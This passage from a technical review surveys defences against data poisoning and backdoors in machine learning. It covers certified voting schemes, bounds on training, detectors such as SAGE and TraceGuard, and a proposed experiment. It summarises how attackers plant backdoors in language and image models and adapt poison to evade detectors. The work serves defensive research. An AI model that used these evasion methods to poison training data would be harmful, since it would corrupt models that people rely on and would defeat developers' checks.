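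2. A short version of a poisoning attack alters the poison group so that training on it would push the targets towards the false label.
3. The learner trains on both groups with the labels they came with, so it learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison.

On a fixed dataset, only the defender can tailor poison to the current model, but a state-aware attacker can usually do so on a stream. Five steps of the attack were enough for the defender, compared with 250 for the attacker.

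For models trained from scratch, the defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to zero, though with only 20 trials the true rate could still exceed 10%. The attacker knew about the defence and had trained their substitute model with it. Training against gradient matching also protected models from several other attacks.

The next table shows results for Bullseye Polytope when the victim trained only the last layer.

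| Defence | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92.0 | 8 |
| DP-SGD with the most noise | 85 | 69.8 | 8 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, limit 8/255 | 5 | 77.8 | 42 |
| Training against poison | 10 | 88.6 | 40 |
| Spectral signatures | 0 | 92.1 | 9 |

Training against poison reduces accuracy far less than ordinary adversarial training does, but takes about five times as long as training without a defence. It also needs a large share of each batch to be in the poison group. When that share was half instead of three quarters, the attack still succeeded 70% of the time. The spectral signatures filter did best here, but Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images, and poison that clusters around a target is easy to filter.

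To train a model against backdoors, the defender has to guess what the trigger might look like. Training with random noise patches reduced the success rate from 70% to 30% for a noisy checkerboard trigger, but only from 80% to 66% for a Firefox logo. Training with patches cut from other training images lowered both rates to about 26%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Guarantees from a vote

The results on clipping and adversarial training against backdoors and targeted poison are all empirical, so a better attack could overturn them. A certificate covers every attack within a stated budget, including those not yet invented.

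Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain a certified guarantee from a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so one poisoned example can corrupt only one model.

Suppose 100 models vote on a picture, 61 for "frog" and 30 for "truck", with the other nine votes going elsewhere. Each corrupted model can at worst switch from frog to truck, which narrows the gap by two. After 15 switches the vote is 46 to 45, and frog still wins. A sixteenth would change the answer. In general, the number of added or removed examples that the vote can withstand is

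$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_{\text{first}} - n_{\text{second}}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_{\text{first}}$ and $n_{\text{second}}$ are the votes for the two leading classes, apart from a small adjustment for ties. An altered example counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one part and the new version may land in another. The guarantee of 15 therefore covers 15 added examples but only seven altered ones.

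On MNIST, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed examples. The equivalent guarantee covered 20 examples on traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10, or 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Gradient matching typically uses 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, far more than the guarantee covers. Splitting the training set into more parts makes a larger winning margin possible, but leaves each model with less data. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on only 200 images.

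Guarantees are larger if the attacker can change only labels, because each model can then learn from all the images while using only the labels in its own part. This version withstood over 600 changed labels on MNIST and over 300 on CIFAR-10 for at least half of the test images.

The voting defence doesn't depend on the attacker's goal. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the defence also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger can't fool the models without poisoned training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models according to a fixed plan.

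The method doesn't scale easily to language models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding 250 documents. Guaranteeing an answer against that many added documents would require a winning margin of about 500 votes, so the developer would have to train at least 500 separate language models.

### Attackers who keep adding poison

Levine and Feizi designed their method for fixed datasets. They sort the examples in each part before training and fix all the random choices, so the order of the data makes no difference. The argument should also work for models that learn from a stream, provided each new example goes to only one model and the models don't influence one another. An attacker who watches the models could choose more effective poison, but each poisoned example would still affect at most one vote.

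The problem is that the budget is a total. An attacker who adds two examples a week passes the limit of 15 in the eighth week. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, by Wang and Feizi, therefore measures attacks in time instead of examples. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* defines two quantities:

- **Earliness** is how long before the end of data collection the attack began.
- **Duration** is the time between the first and last poisoned examples.

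The attacker may add or remove any number of examples while the attack lasts. They can also delay a clean example by blocking it and posting it again later, but they can't give anything a false date.

The defence trains one model a month on recent data and takes a vote among the latest models. Suppose 24 models, each trained on one month of data, agree on an answer. An attack that began 11 months ago can corrupt at most 11 of them, so the 13 older models still form a majority. If each model instead trains on the latest $n$ months, an attack that lasts $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau + n - 1$ models. With six months of data per model, a three-month attack could corrupt up to eight.

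Wang and Feizi tested this by having models sort 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, they could guarantee the predictions for a sizeable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The limit on duration is shorter because the attack may happen at any time, including the months whose models most supported the correct answer.

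The developer has to train only one new model a month, which many developers already do. Each model was a linear classifier on top of a shared, pretrained language model, so making predictions took little extra computation. But the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the shared model, which the developer has to trust.

Using old models can also lower accuracy when the world changes. A single model classified 59% of world news headlines correctly when trained on the latest month, but only 26% when trained on the latest 12 months. For travel headlines, the longer period raised accuracy from 52% to 62%. Over all categories, a model trained on the latest month was right only 54% of the time, so the guarantees are for a fairly weak classifier.

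Time limits and example limits protect against different attackers. Someone who floods the data for a month would exceed a limit of 15 examples but corrupt only one monthly model. Someone who adds one example a month for a year could corrupt 12 of the 24 monthly models but would stay within the limit of 15.

### Bounding the whole training run

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep a single model and work out every state that poison could drive it into. For each parameter, they track a lowest and a highest possible value, $\theta_L$ and $\theta_U$. Before training the two are equal. At each update, they calculate the smallest and largest gradients, $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$, that the attacker could cause by poisoning up to $n$ examples in the current batch, after any poisoning of earlier ones. The range then becomes

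$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \beta \Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \beta \Delta_L$$

At the end of training, they look for the worst outcome within the final range. This works for all three of the attacker's objectives because only the definition of "worst" changes from one objective to another.

If the attacker can add examples of any kind, the learner has to clip the gradients, since otherwise a single extreme example could move a parameter any distance. Take a model with one parameter, batches of 100, a learning rate of 0.1, and gradients clipped to between −1 and 1. An attacker who replaces five examples in each batch can change the average gradient by at most 0.1, and so the parameter by at most 0.01 per update. After 500 updates, the parameter could be off by as much as 5 in either direction, not counting any effect on the gradients of clean examples.

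This example shows why the guarantee weakens as training continues. Sosnin and colleagues often had to use larger batches or fewer epochs than usual to get a useful bound. Their method also assumes that the attacker can cause the worst possible change in every parameter at once, which no real poison could do. The bounds were looser for larger networks and for tasks with many classes.

In one test, they pretrained a small network on retinal scans that excluded one type of abnormality, then fine-tuned its last layers on batches of 6,000 scans. Half the scans in each batch showed the excluded type and might be poisoned. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy dropped to that of the original network. With more than that, the developer can't rule out that fine-tuning made the network less accurate.

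Sosnin and colleagues compared their method with partition voting on MNIST with changed labels, and voting gave the better guarantee in every case. But voting used 3,000 models, while their method trains only one, typically in less than twice the normal training time.

The limit of $n$ poisoned examples applies to each batch, which suits a stream. The attacker may know everything about the training run and adapt during it. The limit fits a shuffled dataset less well, because if 100 examples are poisoned and the developer doesn't know which, all 100 could fall in the same batch. A strict guarantee would therefore have to allow for 100 poisoned examples in every batch.

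### Certificates against state-aware attackers

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) gives a guarantee for a stream that never ends. At each step, the learner receives one example, which comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, such as 5%. The attacker sees the model's entire history before choosing a poisoned example. The limit is on the rate of poisoning, so the total amount of poison can grow forever.

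A simple case shows why a guarantee is still possible. Suppose the learner estimates an average by moving its current estimate a little towards each new number. The clean numbers average 0, and the attacker's can be no larger than 10. If 5% of the numbers come from the attacker, they can raise the estimate to at most 0.5 on average, however long the attack lasts, because the clean numbers keep pulling it back towards 0.

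For other learners, the paper uses the bound

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \sup_{\theta,\, z} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta) \Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model, $z$ is the attacker's example, $\theta'$ is the model after the next update, and $\ell$ measures the harm. The defender may choose any function $\lambda$. If the right side equals $c$, then the harm at each step is at most $c$ plus the expected fall in $\lambda$ during that step. Over many steps, these falls add up to the expected difference between the starting and ending values of $\lambda$. Divided by the number of steps, that difference goes to zero, so the long-run average harm is at most $c$. It is hard to find a $\lambda$ that makes $c$ small, and the paper uses quadratic functions to do so.

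The guarantees apply to estimating an average and to training linear classifiers. In the experiments, classifiers learned to separate pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and a linear model learned to score chatbot answers for helpfulness. The learner calculated guarantees on similar tasks to choose its learning rate and a penalty that keeps the parameters small. None of the attacks tested on the image tasks did more harm than the guarantee allowed. Deep networks are left to future work.

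The guarantee is also weak against accumulative poisoning, because it limits only the long-run average loss. If a model collapses for 100 steps out of 100,000, those steps make up 0.1% of the average. An attacker who wants the model to fail at a particular moment could therefore succeed without violating the guarantee.

### Which guarantees hold in both settings?

The table compares the guarantees. Its entries for partition voting on a stream and for the long-run bound on a fixed dataset extend the published arguments.

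| Guarantee | What it limits | Fixed dataset | Stream with a state-aware attacker | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Size of the change to each image | Yes, for ordinary loss | Not shown | 7 to 9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Partition voting | Total number of changes | Yes | Yes, until the total passes the limit | Many models, each with little data |
| Voting by date | Earliness or duration | Yes, with reliable dates | Yes, with periodic retraining, until the attack lasts too long | Reliance on older models |
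| Bounds on parameters | Poisoned examples per batch | Yes, but loose | Yes, for a run of limited length | Large batches, short training, small networks |
| Long-run bound | Rate of poisoning | Roughly, for one pass in random order | Yes, indefinitely | Only simple models so far |

Partition voting and voting by date carry over best, because their proofs depend only on how many models the attacker can affect. A developer who retrains monthly could get both kinds of protection from the same models. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* notes that voting by date also withstands a limited number of poisoned examples when each model trains on only a few months of data. With 24 models, though, the limit is at most about 12 poisoned examples.

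## What would a defence need to work across settings and objectives?

Voting and bounds on training hold whatever the poison looks like, but so far they cover only small amounts of poison or simple models. A defence that monitors training might cover more if it could avoid the failures in the earlier experiments. It would need a reference model that the poison hasn't affected, a signal that attackers can't hide without weakening the attack, and a threshold that still works when poison is very rare. No published defence appears to meet all three requirements, but several partly meet one.

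### Verified examples, including bad ones

A developer with a fixed dataset has no burn-in phase, but could use a trusted set as a reference instead. The main difficulty is checking the examples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the defence De-Pois assumes by default that 20% of the training data are verified, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Inspection is also unreliable, since annotators in the *META-SIFT* tests missed over 86% of clean-label poison.

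If 1% of a dataset is poisoned in this way and the inspectors miss 86% of the poisoned images, a "trusted" set of 1,000 images would contain eight or nine poisoned ones, and ten were enough to ruin the ASSET detector. A set of 20 images would have about an 84% chance of containing none.

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, uses a very small set and deliberately includes confirmed poison. For CIFAR-10, the set has 22 images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained only on CIFAR-100, turns every image into a list of features. The method then estimates the probability that image $i$ is poisoned:

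$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image. The constant $\tau$ sets how much weight the closest matches get. For example, if $\tau = 13$ and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to the two poisoned images, 0.7 to two clean ones and 0.1 to the rest, its estimated probability of being poisoned is 93%. SAGE removes any image at 50% or above.

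In tests of three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. It removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the dataset, and 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. Against gradient matching, SAGE removed fewer than 900 images, while EPIC removed over 19,000. Accuracy with SAGE still fell from about 95% to 90% in those runs. Removing so few images is unlikely to explain the drop. The retraining may be partly responsible, since models trained with the other defences also ended between 88% and 91%.

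SAGE worked less well elsewhere. Four clean-label backdoors still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time, down from about 90%. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but this was a drop from six successes to two in 20 trials.

Collecting the 22 images is also harder than it sounds, because somebody has to find the two poisoned ones. If 1% of the data are poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of the poisoned images, they would have to look at about 1,400 images on average to find two. An investigation after an attack might find some poisoned images sooner.

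An attacker could target SAGE's central assumption, that unknown poison resembles the confirmed examples, by spreading the poison across the feature space. Han and colleagues identify this as the more fundamental threat but didn't test it. They also didn't test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the verified clean set.

SAGE should also work on a stream, because it scores each image separately and its feature network never trains on the suspect data. But it could start only after someone had confirmed a few poisoned examples.

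### Leaving out the example under test

A developer without trusted data could train reference models on parts of the dataset and score each image with a model that never trained on it. Splitting the data into five parts would require five models, each trained on four fifths of the data, and about four times the compute of an ordinary run. Leaving out one image at a time would take 50,000 runs on CIFAR-10.

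The reference models still train on related poison, though. If an attacker spreads 500 patched images evenly over the five parts, each model trains on about 400 of them, enough to learn to give the other 100 the attacker's label.

Training each reference model on a much smaller part of the dataset reduces the amount of poison in its training data. If the dataset were split into fifty parts, each would contain about ten of the patched images, but only 1,000 images in total. A model trained on so few images would misclassify many clean ones, making it an unreliable reference for what is normal.

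The part has to be small enough to contain less poison than the attack needs, an amount the defender doesn't know. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found that the Blend backdoor succeeded 89.0% of the time with 150 poisoned images and 69.7% of the time with 50. A random third of the dataset with 150 poisoned images would contain about 50 of them, probably enough to implant the backdoor in the reference model. Partition voting has the same weakness when every part contains enough poison to corrupt its model.

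### Records of where the data came from

Provenance records include each example's source as well as its timestamp, so a developer can also train the reference model on data from reputable sources. This takes little computing beyond training the reference model, but the developer has to keep the records from the start.

An accurate record of where data came from can still mislead. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, by buying expired domains that the collection links to. Those domains accounted for around 40,000 images, all at addresses that had once been legitimate. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, describe a similar problem with Wikipedia. An attacker can edit pages just before a scheduled snapshot,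 so the changes enter the dataset before volunteers can undo them. Standard data security also fails to stop insiders and people with spoofed credentials.

Provenance works best when the poison comes from one source or one period. If an attacker adds five examples through each of 50 sources, no single source looks especially bad, and excluding any one removes only 2% of the poison.

Even so, records are the closest substitute for a burn-in phase, as long as at least one large source is clean. A developer could also use the records to choose which examples to verify, or start from a set that T-Core selects automatically.

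### A signal that the attack depends on

A clean reference model helps little if the attacker can make poisoned data look normal to it. Several detectors assume that clean and poisoned images have separate features, but Qi and colleagues showed that attackers can suppress this separation by changing only the training data.

On CIFAR-10, the detector SPECTRE removed 96.4% of ordinary Blend poison and reduced the attack's success rate from 89.0% to 5.7%. It removed only 6.9% of an adapted version, which succeeded 76.5% of the time without a defence and 69.0% with it. Adapting the attack to avoid detection therefore lowered its undefended success rate by 12.5 points. An adapted patch-based attack lost almost no effectiveness. It succeeded 97.5% of the time undefended, and SPECTRE found none of its poison. The adapted attacks were easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images, so some separation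 between poisoned and clean images remained, but the attacks clearly didn't depend on it.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, instead ask what a successful attack can't do without. Let $J$ measure how strongly a model behaves as the attacker wants, and suppose the attack succeeds if the poison raises $J$ by at least $\kappa$. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta J = R + \epsilon \sum_z I(z) \ge \kappa$$

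where $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data and $z$ is a pattern that several poisoned examples have in common, such as a trigger. $I(z)$ is the combined push those examples give towards the attacker's goal, and $R$ is everything the approximation leaves out. If there are $m$ patterns and $R$ is too small to produce the attack by itself, at least one pattern must satisfy

$$I(z) \ge \frac{\kappa - |R|}{\epsilon\, m}$$

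With $\kappa = 0.5$, $|R| = 0.1$ and two patterns, the push must be at least 20 if the attacker poisons 1% of the data, and at least 200 if they poison 0.1%. An attacker who poisons less of the data therefore needs each poisoned example to push harder, or a larger share of them to push in the same direction.

The argument shows that a common push must exist, but a defender may not be able to detect it. For instance, the poisons that EPIC is designed to find have individual gradients that are far apart, even though they push towards a common target. The argument also depends on $R$ being small, which is hard to check for a deep network.

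TraceGuard filters collections of captioned images before training, without measuring the push directly. It uses pretrained networks to calculate six features of each example, including ones that reflect how often a phrase recurs and whether similar images have similar captions. It then ranks the examples in five ways, looks for those near the top of several rankings, and chooses how many to remove without knowing the poisoning rate. Li, Xiao and colleagues say that whether these features separate poisoned from clean data is an empirical question.

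In tests of 19 targeted and backdoor attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. After removal, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 cases. The choice of examples mattered for one backdoor, BadCLIP++, which worked 4.2% of the time after TraceGuard's removals and 88.8% of the time after the same number of examples were removed at random.

Tests of attackers who knew about the defence gave mixed support to the idea that an attack needs the signal the defence detects. Adapting BadCLIP++ cut the share of poison found from 100% to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without a defence from 87.4% to 8.1%, as expected if the attack needs the signal. For another backdoor, adapting the attack cut detection from 100% to 12.7%, while its success rate without a defence was 33.9%, compared with 26.5% before. Those success rates varied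 a lot between runs, but there was no sign that hiding had weakened the attack.

A detector can miss a property that an attack needs, because the signal also depends on the network used to measure it. TraceGuard found all of the BadCLIP++ poison with one pretrained network and 1% of it with another.

In a similar test on streams, Memorization Discrepancy did reasonably well, because poison made to avoid high scores did much less damage. For a backdoor in a fixed dataset, there is no obvious reason why avoiding high scores would weaken the attack, since two late checkpoints can agree on the attacker's label while the attack works perfectly.

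### Detection with a guarantee

Esfandiari and colleagues look for the attack's effect on predictions. They compare a model trained on known clean data with one trained on suspect data and ask whether any label is plausible to both. For each label $y$, they calculate a p-value, the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than input $x$ fits $y$. They then calculate

$$p_\cap(x) = \max_y \min\big(p_{\text{clean}}(x,y),\; p_{\text{suspect}}(x,y)\big)$$

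and flag the input if the result is at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$.

For a stop sign with a trigger on it, the clean model might give "stop" a p-value of 0.60 and "speed limit" 0.01, while the suspect model might give them 0.02 and 0.70. The smaller p-value is 0.02 for "stop" and 0.01 for "speed limit". $p_\cap$ is the larger of these two, 0.02, so a threshold of 0.05 flags the sign.

If both datasets are clean and independent, the true label stays above the threshold in each model with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^2$, or 9.75% for a threshold of 0.05. An effective attack always triggers the test at a suitable threshold, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

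The guarantee has demanding conditions:

- **Clean data:** The defender needs a sample that is known to be clean.
- **Exchangeability:** The order of the clean examples must carry no information. This suits a shuffled dataset but not a stream whose content changes over time.
- **Labels:** There must be a finite number of possible labels, which rules out regression.
- **Effectiveness:** An attack counts as effective on an input only if the clean model rejects the attacker's label and the suspect model accepts no other. This is almost the same as saying that the test will flag it.

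The last condition makes the theorem less surprising than the paper's title suggests. The independence assumption is also questionable, because in the main experiments the suspect dataset was made by adding poison to the clean one.

The measured results are still good. On CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates of 0.1% to 1%, the test missed 1.2% to 2.4% of patched images and flagged 0.8% to 1.6% of clean ones. At a rate of 0.002%, it missed about 48% of patched images, although the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. The poisoning rates understate how much data was poisoned, because the researchers patched a new random sample in every epoch. The test also worked on Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching, where it missed 9% of attacks and had a 3% false alarm rate over 100 pairs of models.

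In the patch tests, the inputs were images that neither model had trained on, so the results don't show that the method can clean a training set. But checking the attacked input has an advantage against both targeted and backdoor attacks, because the attacker's goal is a wrong prediction on that input and the attacker can't avoid it without giving up the attack. Availability poisoning can usually be detected from ordinary accuracy, without this check. The defender has to run a second, clean model alongside the main one, and may not see the attacked input until after deployment.

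### When poison is very rare

Suppose a dataset has a million examples, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector finds 99% of the poison with a false alarm rate of 1%. It misses two or three poisoned examples and flags about 10,000 clean ones. The chance that a flagged example is poisoned is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00025}{0.99 \times 0.00025 + 0.01 \times 0.99975} \approx 2.4\%$$

Deleting everything flagged may work well, because the two or three poisoned examples left are probably too few for most backdoors and the dataset shrinks by only 1%. But the 10,000 lost examples are more likely to be unusual ones, such as rare dialects or uncommon diseases, which a model can't easily learn from the rest of the data. The detector would also be nearly useless for identifying an attacker, since 97 or 98 of every 100 accusations would be wrong.

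For half of the flags to be correct, the developer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.025%. Setting a threshold for that rate takes a lot of clean data, because a trusted set of 1,000 examples would produce only 0.25 false alarms on average. To expect even ten, the developer would need 40,000 trusted examples, far more than anyone is likely to verify by hand.

A second test could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, the two together would flag only about 100 clean examples and miss about five poisoned ones. Independence is unlikely, though, because an odd but harmless example tends to look odd in several ways. When Li, Xiao and colleagues ran TraceGuard on a clean collection of captioned images, it removed 5% of the data overall, but 43% of the examples that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of its six features.

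TraceGuard also removed data when there was no poison to find, discarding 5% to 10% of the data in clean single-source collections and 20% in a clean mixed one. In tests that varied the poisoning rate, it found none of the BadCLIP++ poison at any rate below 5%, but it had found all of it in the main test at a rate of only about 0.3%, so the composition of the dataset evidently matters as well as the rate.

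Even a high detection rate may not stop an attack if the attacker adds more poison than the attack needs. A detector that finds 99% of 10,000 poisoned examples leaves 100 behind. In one failure, TraceGuard found 91% of the poison, but removing those examples reduced the attack's success rate only from 81.2% to 79.0%. Removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%.

On a stream, the arrival order can make rare poison easier to notice. In batches of 100, a 1% false alarm rate produces about one false flag per batch. If all 250 poisoned examples arrive together, they fill two and a half batches, and nearly all of them raise flags. If they are spread evenly over the million examples, one arrives every 40 batches, and its flag is hard to tell from a false alarm.

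### Testing whether a defence transfers

Most published tests change several conditions at once, so they can't show why a defence fails in a new setting. A better design would vary these five separately:

| Condition | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Order of the data | Stream; shuffled fixed dataset |
| Starting point | Random parameters; clean burn-in; model pretrained on other data |
| Objective | Availability; targeted; backdoor |
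| Poisoning rate | 0.1%; 1%; 10% |
| Attacker's knowledge | Substitute model only; current model (streams only); the defence as well |

There are 135 possible combinations, since nobody can adapt a fixed dataset to the current model. Running each one five times with the defence and five times without it would take 1,350 training runs. A smaller study could start from one standard setting and change one condition at a time, but it should test every combination of data order and starting point, because the usual comparison, between a stream after burn-in and a fixed dataset from scratch, changes both at once.

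Each attack also needs to be tested without the defence, using exactly the same poison, including any changes the attacker made to avoid detection. One of the 19 attacks in the TraceGuard tests, CorruptEncoder, succeeded only 0.02% of the time without a defence, so finding all of its poison didn't show that TraceGuard could stop a working attack. A reasonable rule would be to draw conclusions about protection only where the undefended attack succeeds at least half the time or causes a clear loss of accuracy.

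Two further controls take little effort. Running the defence on clean data shows what a developer loses by using it when there is no attack. Removing the same number of examples at random shows whether it matters which examples the defence removes.

### The smallest test of Memorization Discrepancy

Four kinds of run could test the gap that Zhu and colleagues acknowledged. They would use the original ResNet-18, batch size of 100 and learning rate of 0.1. Burn-in would use half of CIFAR-10 and the later data would come from the other half, so that a burn-in checkpoint never scores an image it has trained on.

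| Starting point | Later data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 40 clean epochs | Stream with accumulative poison | Check that the original result still holds |
| 40 clean epochs | Fixed dataset, 5% BadNets poison | Test a backdoor with a clean checkpoint |
| Random parameters | The same poisoned dataset | Test training from scratch |
| Random parameters | The same dataset without poison | Measure normal scores and accuracy |

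The experiment would then go as follows:

1. In the runs on fixed datasets, train for 40 epochs and save checkpoints at the start and after epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40. In the runs with a burn-in phase, keep its checkpoints as well.
2. Confirm that the undefended backdoor succeeds on at least 90% of patched test images.
3. Calculate Memorization Discrepancy for every training image and every pair of checkpoints. Do the same for 1,000 patched images that the model never trains on, to separate memorisation of individual images from learning the patch.
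4. For each pair, calculate how often a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean image with the same label. Guessing gives 50%.
5. Set a threshold that flags 1% of a trusted set included in the training data, and record how much poison it catches.
6. Repeat everything with five random seeds.

If the backdoor defeats the measure as predicted, poison should score higher close to 50% of the time or less for epochs 20 and 40 of the from-scratch run. The measure might do better on earlier pairs of epochs, because the model learns the patch between them. If poison scored higher 90% of the time even for epochs 20 and 40, the prediction would be wrong for this backdoor.

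The run with a clean burn-in phase would help explain a failure. If the measure worked in that run but not when training from scratch, the likely cause would be the missing clean checkpoint. If it failed in both, the measure would probably be unsuited to this type of poison, and a better reference model wouldn't be enough.

The training would take only a few hours at the speed of EPIC's undefended runs (78 minutes for 200 epochs), plus the time to generate the stream poison. The next network to try would be VGG-11, where there were problems with the measure even on a stream. Repeating the runs with an availability poison and a targeted poison would then test the two objectives for which the prediction is less certain.
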